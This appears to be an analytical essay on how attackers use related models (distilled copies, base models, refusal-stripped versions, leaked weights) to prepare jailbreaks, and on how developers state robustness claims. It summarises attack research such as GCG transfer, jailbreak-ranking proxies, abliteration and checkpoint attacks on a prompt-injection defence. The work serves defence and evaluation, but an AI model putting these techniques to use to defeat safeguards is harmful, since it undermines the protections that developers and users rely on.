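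Next, they checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They calculated the probability that a random prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Prediction was never poor between very similar models, but it was also good between some dissimilar ones. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of those, or 15 pairs.

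An audience member objected that a Llama model would look almost identical on this measure before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell agreed, and replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, because shared refusals can't produce the similarity. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the objection describes the situation of an attacker who holds the target's base model. However similar the two models are, the base model has no trained refusals for the attacker to practise on.

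### Distilling a student from the target

To change similarity directly, Angell and colleagues trained three students on answers from teachers in other model families: Qwen2.5-7B on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B. Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. Because the teacher received only harmless requests, an attacker could do the same to a hosted model without sending suspicious prompts, though the volume might attract attention.

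Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. It rose most for the Gemma teacher, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. For the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one Llama model into another hardly changed their similarity.

They then tested transfer in two ways. For the existing jailbreaks, they selected the prompts that worked well on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs, though only a little for the smaller models. It rose because success on the student became a better predictor of success on the teacher. No prompt became more effective, since the prompts and the teacher stayed the same throughout.

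For example, a role-play jailbreak called AIM worked very well on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B. After distillation from Llama, the Qwen student also refused it. AIM prompts would then have dropped out of the selection, which would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed.

The other test used GCG to generate new prompts on each student before and after distillation. Prompts from the distilled student always transferred better. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, close to 50% in relative terms for larger ones, and larger again for the largest. A developer would need the absolute rates to judge the risk, because a relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 4% to 6% or from 40% to 60%.

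The intervention is much stronger evidence than the correlation. Two Llama models may have similar hidden states, but the same jailbreaks could also work on both because they share a developer, much of their training data and probably similar safety training. In the intervention, the teacher is fixed and the student keeps its architecture, vocabulary and pretraining, so the extra training must have caused the rise. Distillation turns an unrelated model into a relative of roughly equal ability, so the GCG result is close to a direct estimate of the gain from relatedness, at least when success means that the target breaks its rules.

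It is less certain which aspect of the training mattered. The published abstract's claim that distillation "causally increases transfer" seems right, but it doesn't establish that similarity was the cause. Transfer and similarity did not rise in step, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They also had no student trained on a different model's answers to the same requests, which would have shown whether the teacher's own answers were needed or any fine-tuning of this kind would have helped. When a listener raised a similar doubt about the student's new resistance to AIM, Angell said he didn't think they had enough evidence to tell the explanations apart.

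The benefit of a copy probably also depends on the attack. Persona-style jailbreaks such as AIM transferred far more often than ones that disguise the request with a cipher. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that alter a model's hidden states directly instead of its input. These jailbroke the language models they were built for but failed on others. Between vision-language models, they could transfer if the models' internal geometries were sufficiently aligned. A copy that is internally more similar to the target might therefore help most with attacks on hidden states, and less with persona-style jailbreaks that work on many models anyway.

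### A proxy that only predicts refusals

An attacker may not need a student that can answer questions. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, trained a model only to predict which of two prompts was more likely to get past a target. They needed many prompts that were nearly alike but had different success rates, so they used an attack that breaks a harmful question into fragments. They wrote 75 versions of each of 80 questions and sent every version to each target 20 times.

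The proxy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 60 of the questions. The table shows how often it correctly ranked two versions of an unseen question, where guessing would score 50%.

| Target | Which version is less likely to get a short refusal | Which version is more likely to get a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama | 90.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen | 79.2% | 73.5% |

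The headline figure of 91.1% is for predicting refusals, and the study counted any answer longer than 300 characters as a non-refusal. Predicting harm was harder, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the judge, whose verdicts are more subjective than a length count. They also excluded pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, so these scores cover only the easier comparisons. The proxy predicted harmful answers correctly 83% to 84% of the time for new versions of questions it had already seen, so some of what it learned was specific to the question.

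The proxy was still useful for choosing prompts. On GPT-4o mini, trying prompts in the order it recommended cut the expected number of queries before the first success from 65.5 to 14.7 on one benchmark and from 11.0 to 1.8 on another. But its training data took 60 × 75 × 20 = 90,000 queries to the target. The proxy saved roughly 9 to 51 queries per question, so an attacker would have to attack about 1,800 to 9,800 questions to save more queries than the training used. Unlike the requests in Angell and colleagues' experiment, all of those training queries are attempted attacks, and a provider can log them. A smaller training set might be enough, but no minimum size was reported.

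Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and that a small proxy may not model much larger targets well. The targets were also easy to attack, with about 40% to 69% of tries succeeding without the proxy. A target that resists almost every attack would give the proxy few successes to learn from, so the method seems least likely to work on robust targets, where an attacker would most need it.

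### Whether copies keep the teacher's refusals

Angell said in his talk that a distilled student model kept refusing harmful requests when its training data included its own refusals. Without them, he said, "You completely break the safety training", and other researchers had seen the same with ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker may therefore be able to choose whether a copy keeps refusing.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, made a copy with no refusals in the mix. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on 25,000 of its answers to ordinary medical questions, at an estimated cost of $12. They then gave all three models 50 harmful medical requests:

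| Model | Gave a substantive answer | Answer flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B before distillation | 78% | 46% |
| Distilled copy | 94% | 86% |

The sample is small, but the gap between the copy and the teacher is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety classifier rated them differently on ten requests, and in all ten it rated the copy unsafe and the teacher safe. On 5,000 automatically generated requests, the unsafe rates were 65% for the copy, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the original Llama model.

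The two measures in the teacher's row seem to conflict, though. If the teacher gave a substantive answer only 14% of the time, it declined 43 of the 50 requests, yet the classifier flagged 33 of its answers as unsafe. At least 26 answers must have been counted as both refusals and unsafe. One of the two measures is unreliable here, and the size of the safety gap depends on which one readers trust.

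Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers and safety does not. The claim about safety is well supported, but hardly surprising given that the training data contained no refusals. The claim about medical skill is doubtful. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the copy's answers were less like the teacher's than the original Llama model's had been (0.42 against 0.50), and on another they were only slightly closer (0.35 against 0.32). The copy may have learned little from the teacher and become less safe because of fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning a second Llama model on medical answers from another source would have tested this.

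They also prepared jailbreaks on the teacher and tried 100 of them on the copy, and all 100 worked. An attacker who wants to break the teacher needs jailbreaks to transfer in the other direction, from the copy to the teacher. The result is also weak evidence of shared vulnerabilities, since the copy was already unsafe on most harmful requests.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, testing 32 open models. Five were students that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. They conclude that this kind of distillation causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". In their overall ranking, which uses each model's worst result on each dataset, the students did consistently worse than the models they had started from. The starkest case was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When an attacker added encouraging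 text to the end of the request, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 7.9% for the original and 58.6% for the student.

The detailed results are more mixed. Against the same type of attack, two of the five students resisted better than their starting models, and two showed little improvement. One of the two that did better came from Qwen3-8B, which also reasons before it answers. These are the attack success rates for that pair on another benchmark, SorryBench:

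| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Student trained from it on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the end of the request | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Text written into the start of the answer | 36.5% | 37.3% |

This may be the fairest of the five comparisons. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either its reasoning or its final answer was unsafe, and they found that their judge tended to flag reasoning that merely discussed harm. A student that writes out its reasoning gives such a judge more to flag than an original that only answers. This could explain some of the Llama student's 50-point rise, but probably not all of it, given its size.

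The baselines also limit what the study can show about copying. Three of the five students started from base models, which had no safety training to lose. Only the two that started from instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B and the Llama model, can show a loss of safety. The 32 models also did not include R1, the teacher, so the results can't show whether the students failed to pick up its refusals or faithfully copied a teacher that refused too little. That difference matters to a developer worried about copies of its own model.

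### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A copy may also inherit traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

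Cloud and colleagues explained this by shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let both start from weights θ, let the teacher's weights then move by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how the outputs for some input change with the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by about

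η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input was about. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the argument fails. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with independent starting points.

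Two 2026 papers dispute parts of this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that traits can pass between base models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. If it is right, an attacker who retrains all of a student's weights shouldn't expect the effect. Cloud and colleagues saw it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results don't show whether the effect requires LoRA.

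The traits in these experiments are mostly tastes, such as a favourite animal or colour, which are very different from a weakness in a model's refusals. But if shared initialisation matters for refusals too, a copy that starts from the target's own base model should be more useful for practising attacks than one that starts from another model. Angell and colleagues found some gain with students from other model families, so a shared start isn't necessary. It isn't always enough either, since Meade and colleagues' triggers hardly transferred to the 7B Llama 2 chat model even from a sibling trained on its answers. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with an easier attack.

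## Which related weights attackers can obtain in practice

Attackers can get a model related to the target by downloading a published base model, downloading or making a version with its refusals removed, training a copy on the target's answers (distillation), or obtaining leaked or stolen weights. Anyone can check what is available for download, but the evidence on distilled copies of closed models comes mostly from companies and governments that object to them. Outsiders learn of a theft only if someone discloses it.

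### Base models and open relatives of closed models

For many open models, the developer publishes the base model too, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone claiming that such a model is robust should assume that every attacker has the base model. OpenAI didn't publish the base version of gpt-oss-20b, but Jack Morris's approximation of it shows that withholding it gives only partial protection.

A company can also publish the base model of a product it runs as a service. In March 2024, xAI released the base weights of Grok-1, the model then behind its Grok chatbot. After that, attackers could download the base model but could only query the chatbot itself.

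More often, a company that keeps its best models closed publishes a separate open model, as Google does with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Google describes Gemma as built from the same research and technology as Gemini, and the two use the same tokens, but that doesn't establish that they share weights. A smaller model is usually pretrained separately, so any similarity is more likely to come from shared data or distillation. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether the weights are related, though the developer knows. Versions of these open models with refusals removed also circulate. *Uncensored*, a collection by the Hugging Face user rxcs, lists one of gpt-oss-20b.

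### Refusal-stripped versions

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. The number of distinct models is probably smaller, because uploaders often post the same model at several levels of precision. The count matters less than it seems, because an attacker who can't find a version of a particular open model with its refusals removed can make one. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and a public tool called Heretic now removes refusals from mainstream models.

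Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that had its refusals removed and that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 without refusals from the same uploader still available in November. Taking a model down also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

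Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that removing its safeguards made it comply with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The start-up Abliteration has built a commercial model on GLM-5.3, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company says the model keeps GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability and will do offensive security work, but won't write about self-harm or child sexual abuse. Customers who can only query such a service don't hold any weights, but they can still have it write attacks, as Halloran's stripped models did.

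### Measuring what a stripped model can do

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, offers a way to measure what removing the safeguards exposes. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes software that removes a model's refusals, either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal signal behind them. It then tests the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions and its compliance with dangerous requests, and combines the two:

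effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference between this score with the safeguards removed and with them in place. In an invented example, a model answers 60% of hazardous chemistry questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests with its safeguards in place and 90% once they are removed. Its score rises from 3% to 54%, a gap of 51 points. A smaller model with the same compliance rates but only 30% accuracy has a gap of about 26 points. Its gap is smaller because it has less hazardous knowledge, even though its refusals are just as easy to remove.

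FAR.AI's researchers tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models knew more chemistry, and removing safeguards greatly increased compliance with harmful requests, so the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with size.

The score is rough. If the questions have four options, a model that always complies but knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it answers as on the ones it refuses. A multiple-choice score may not carry over to the open-ended answers an attacker wants. The toolkit uses only two ways of removing safeguards, so a better method might expose more.

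For a developer who publishes weights, this is still close to the right measurement, because it estimates what an attacker can get from a relative alone (S(R) in the game's notation). It doesn't measure how much the stripped copy would help someone attack a hosted model.

### The distillation campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the accusation on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't inspect the logs behind it.

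In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven labs of further campaigns. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

| Company | February 2026 account | September 2026 account | In the advisory |
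|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days | No |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; bought transcripts | No |
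| StepFun | Not accused | Not accused | Yes |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of them became training data. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. It later accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

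If the figures are even roughly right, they matter for the query budget in a robustness claim, because a limit on each account does little to restrict an attacker who can open thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that combined rate, the 90,000 queries that Zhang and colleagues needed to train their refusal predictor would take less than an hour, although filters would be more likely to detect those queries because they were attempted jailbreaks.

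SenseTime's alleged method is even harder to cover with a query limit. Anthropic reports that the company bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. An attacker could train a copy this way without querying the target. Under the usual labels, this attacker has no-box access, even though they hold a related model distilled from the target.

### Replies and interests

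*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that China's foreign ministry urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Common use is a defense of distillation itself, but these companies could still have broken access rules to do it.

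Stan (2026) wrote in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that, as of 10 September, the foreign ministry had not answered the specific allegations and, as far as was publicly known, neither had the companies. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, the company did not respond to the *Global Times* before publication, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

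The accusers have interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February account to argue that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. The agencies present distillation as a threat to US technological leadership, and protecting that leadership is part of their job.

The advisory also gives dates that can't be right. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 might explain why Sonnet 4.5 is on the list.

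It is also unclear whether Kimi K3 counts as a relative of Claude Fable 5. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic describes the campaigns it detected as targeting its Opus-class models. In July, before either document appeared, outside researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled at all (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Including Kimi K3 among the relatives in a robustness claim for Fable 5 would be the cautious choice.

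Large-scale collection probably took place, because the accounts are specific and have drawn little rebuttal of their details. It is much less clear how closely the resulting models resemble Claude. Angell and colleagues made a student measurably more similar to its teacher by training it on 52,000 answers, and even Xiaomi's campaign was almost eight times that size. But the student in that study had little other new training to dilute the effect, while these companies train large models on a great deal of other data, and the exchange counts don't show what share of the training data came from Claude.

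Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models. Laboratory results are more mixed, and GLM-5.3 evidently refuses some requests, since people strip its safeguards.

### What the new defences reduce

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure covers only reasoning tokens, the text Claude generates as it works towards an answer.

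*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against distillation. New accounts can no longer edit the conversation history preceding Claude's reasoning, which had been one way to expose that reasoning. Classifiers block attempts to extract it, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and are charged for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, which is slight evidence against the view that commercial interest explains everything it says about distillation.

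Hiding the reasoning makes a copy less capable. In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. That gap would matter to a rival lab, but it may not matter to an attacker who wants a model to practise jailbreaks on, because the attacker needs a student that refuses and complies where the target does. Angell and colleagues' students became more useful for practising jailbreaks after training on ordinary answers to harmless questions, which a useful service has to keep providing.

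The reduction also applies only to new extraction that Anthropic can detect. Labs keep the transcripts they have already collected and the models they have already trained. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to less protected models. It says Z.ai had already done this when it gave up on Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

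### Leaks and thefts

Distillation gives an attacker a model's answers but not its weights, even when officials call it theft. Leaked weights allow gradient attacks on the exact model that leaked. If that model is an ancestor of the target, its weights also provide one endpoint of an interpolated path.

Model weights have leaked at least twice without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a base model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Other groups soon built aligned models on LLaMA, including Vicuna. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that Mistral had trained it from Llama 2. Llama 2's weights were already public, so attackers could obtain both the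 leaked model and the model it was trained from.

These cases became public because the leakers posted the files. A rival or an intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record probably undercounts theft, though it is hard to say by how much. Attackers may also obtain weights from repositories. AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, as Stokel-Walker mentions, and companies store unpublished models there. A developer may therefore be wrong about which of its checkpoints are still private.

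### Whether attackers use relatives against the original

None of this is evidence that anyone has used a related model to attack the model it came from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. As the "just use the base model" objection predicts, they get the output they want directly from the uncensored model and don't need to attack the original.

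Anthropic's two reports on distillation campaigns don't describe a lab using its copy to prepare jailbreaks against Claude either. When the labs wanted to get past Claude's protections, they experimented on Claude itself. According to Anthropic, one lab sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. This suggests that an attacker with enough accounts may find it easier to practise on the target than on a copy. The new limits and charges for repeated attempts make practising on the target more expensive, and might push attackers towards practising offline.

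The company would have trouble noticing if they did, because its service would receive only the finished prompt. A jailbreak that succeeds on an account's first attempt could have been practiced on a related model, but it could also have come from work on an unrelated model, from a forum, or from a person with a good idea. Telling these apart would usually take evidence from the attacker's side, such as a seized computer or a confession.

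## How developers word robustness claims, and what a complete claim contains

AI companies make many of their public robustness claims in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Two cards from September 2026, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, describe in fair detail what testers could see and how hard they tried, but neither card's account of its safeguard tests describes an attacker who holds weights related to the target.

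### Two system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts in a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%. These scores are for the models without the filters used in production. Attacker models wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says that low scores for those models are expected. The gap between the two scores therefore probably exaggerates Astra's improvement. A sentence in an OpenAI announcement gives both percentages without the interval or this warning.

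The test is also a transfer experiment, though OpenAI doesn't present it as one. The attackers targeted earlier models, and their prompts worked on Astra between 1.7% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the subject. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers who practise on Astra's predecessors. But in the card's description of training, OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra inherited any of its predecessors' weights, and it didn't compare these prompts with ones prepared on another company's model. OpenAI had also trained Astra against similar attackers, although half the test prompts came from an attacker it had kept out of training. The attackers were language models writing prompts, so the result provides little evidence about attacks that use a related model's gradients or hidden states.

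OpenAI tested the whole system, including the filters, in other ways. Its own red team (people and programs that attack a system to test it) could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies. Four outside organisations could learn which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI calls this grey-box access, which is yet another use of the term. The internal red team found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to mitigate, and the outside organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

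One part of the automated search for attacks on Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only computation by the model under attack. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6. Because the Astra figure is partial, readers can't tell which model was searched more extensively.

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a "helpful-only" checkpoint of Astra to measure what the model could do in biology. This related model could also have been useful for preparing jailbreaks, but the safeguards section doesn't mention anyone using such a checkpoint that way.

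Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Some outsiders can therefore already query the same weights with fewer restrictions, and an attacker who took over a Mythos account might not need to jailbreak Fable.

Anthropic's main claim is that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such a jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective on many tasks, and very helpful to the attacker. The claim would still hold if less severe jailbreaks were found, and Anthropic says it doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

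The most informative test came from Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for known software vulnerabilities. It never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions it succeeded by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and using a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided, which in the security game means that the target contributes little. Anthropic could have tested this by running the second model alone on the same tasks, but it doesn't report doing so.

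| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model alone for refusal scores; the whole system for red-teaming | The model with its cybersecurity filters |
| Testers' extra access | Private reasoning and safeguard policies; for outsiders, which stage blocked a request | For the automated attacker, notice of blocks and the ability to return to an earlier point |
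| Effort | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search | 400 calls for the automated attacker; 74 hours by one outside team |
| Other models used | Earlier GPT models, as the original targets of the prompts | A helpful-only model as attacker; a weaker model as assistant |
| Main result | Refusal rates with intervals; no qualifying jailbreak from four outside teams | No critical jailbreak found |

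Anthropic doesn't say where its automated attacker came from. If it is a helpful-only Claude model, the company already tests with a related model and could easily say so. Halloran's experiments suggest that when one model writes prompts to attack another, it matters little whether the two are related, so the attacker's origin may not affect the result much.

### What safety cases add

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues write one for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Their main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise expected large-scale harm above a set threshold. They limit the argument to novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

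The developer in this example measures how long red-team members take to get harmful requests fulfilled and compares that with how long novices would be willing to spend. This is more useful than a success rate alone, but the result depends on what the red team has access to. Each time a member does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time a novice would need to get a new account. If a member spends 20 hours on prompts and would have lost five accounts, each taking six hours to replace, the recorded effort is 50 hours. An attacker who spent the same 20 hours working on a related model run locally would lose no accounts. If the resulting prompts also worked on the developer's model, the evaluation would overstate the effort required by 30 hours.

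Clymer and colleagues say that the red team should have at least as much access as the novices it represents. Novices can download public models, so this rule already implies that the red team should have any public models related to the target.

Google DeepMind's approach, described by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, goes further by giving the red team extra advantages, because real attackers may try harder. Examples include full knowledge of the safeguards and looser thresholds for triggering them. Access to the weights of related models would be another advantage, and Yang and colleagues' work with checkpoints suggests that it could be a powerful one.

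Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases. They warn that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different to another team. They also discuss marginal risk, the argument that a system is no worse than some baseline. For an aligned version of an open model, the natural baseline is what people can already do with the public base model, so a marginal-risk claim is close to a claim about the target's contribution. A marginal-risk claim should name the baseline and its date. Otherwise, a company could keep the same wording while other developers' releases made the baseline more dangerous.

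The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers do less of some kinds of testing on a model that is "similarly safe" to one they have already assessed. This provision bears on robustness claims only indirectly, because it compares the two models' risks, not what attackers hold. A new model could match an old one on every benchmark even if attackers held the new model's base model and nothing related to the old model. A developer that reuses an old robustness result should therefore check that attackers don't hold closer relatives of the new model than of the old one.

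### The fields of a complete claim

None of these documents gives a standard format for a robustness claim. A reasonable format would have ten fields: the target and its version, the attacker's goal, the relatives the attacker holds, the access to each relative, the access to the target, the budget, the judge, the result with its interval, the date, and the events that would void the claim. Most of these fields follow from the security game, but several are easy to fill in badly.

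A complete claim has to name the target, including everything around the model. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The weights were the same in both tests, but the failure rate was about eleven times higher without the system prompt. Neither test included the extra filters that Anthropic uses in production.

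Whether an attack counts as a jailbreak can depend on the goal and the judge. After a researcher reported jailbreaking the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic replied that Fable hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also said that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate safeguards. Both could be right if the researcher was claiming that the model broke its rules and Anthropic was claiming that nobody gained dangerous help. SecurityWeek also reported that, at Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had cited over 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. Even if genuine, the researcher's examples wouldn't refute a claim about universal jailbreaks unless the same technique worked on a wide range of requests.

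A budget should specify the number of attempts as well as the amount of computation. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, averaged over queries. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%. The figures don't conflict, because the two tests used different attacks, but the model would seem much more robust to a reader who saw only the first. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests handle this well by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the budget.

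OpenAI's interval of 88.4% to 94.4% reflects only how much the refusal rate might vary with a different sample of similar prompts. It doesn't account for a new kind of attack, which could produce a refusal rate far outside that range.

### Rewriting "near-zero attack success"

Yang and colleagues tested SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection whose developers had reported near-zero success for the GCG attack. The table uses two of these tests to fill in the fields for one defended model, and shows how much the fields can change a claim.

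| Field | Attacker with the target only | Attacker with relatives too |
|---|---|---|
| Target and version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct after SecAlign training, without other filters | The same |
| Goal | Make the answer begin with a harmless word that a planted instruction asks for | The same |
| Relatives held | None | The model before SecAlign training, and checkpoints from that training |
| Access to each relative | Not applicable | Full weights |
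| Access to the target | Full weights | Full weights |
| Budget | As many GCG steps as the checkpoint attack | The same |
| Judge | A check of the answer's first word | The same |
| Result | 6 of 50 samples (12%; 95% interval 6% to 24%) | 44 of 50 samples (88%; 76% to 94%) |
| Date | 2025 | 2025 |
| Events that void the claim | New weights or prompt format; a stronger attack; attackers obtaining the relatives in the next column | New weights or prompt format; a stronger attack |

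The claim might read: "In 2025 tests on 50 samples, attackers with this model's weights made it obey a planted instruction 12% of the time. Attackers who also had its starting model and training checkpoints succeeded 88% of the time, with the same number of search steps." This is still short, and readers would not summarise the attack success rate as near-zero.

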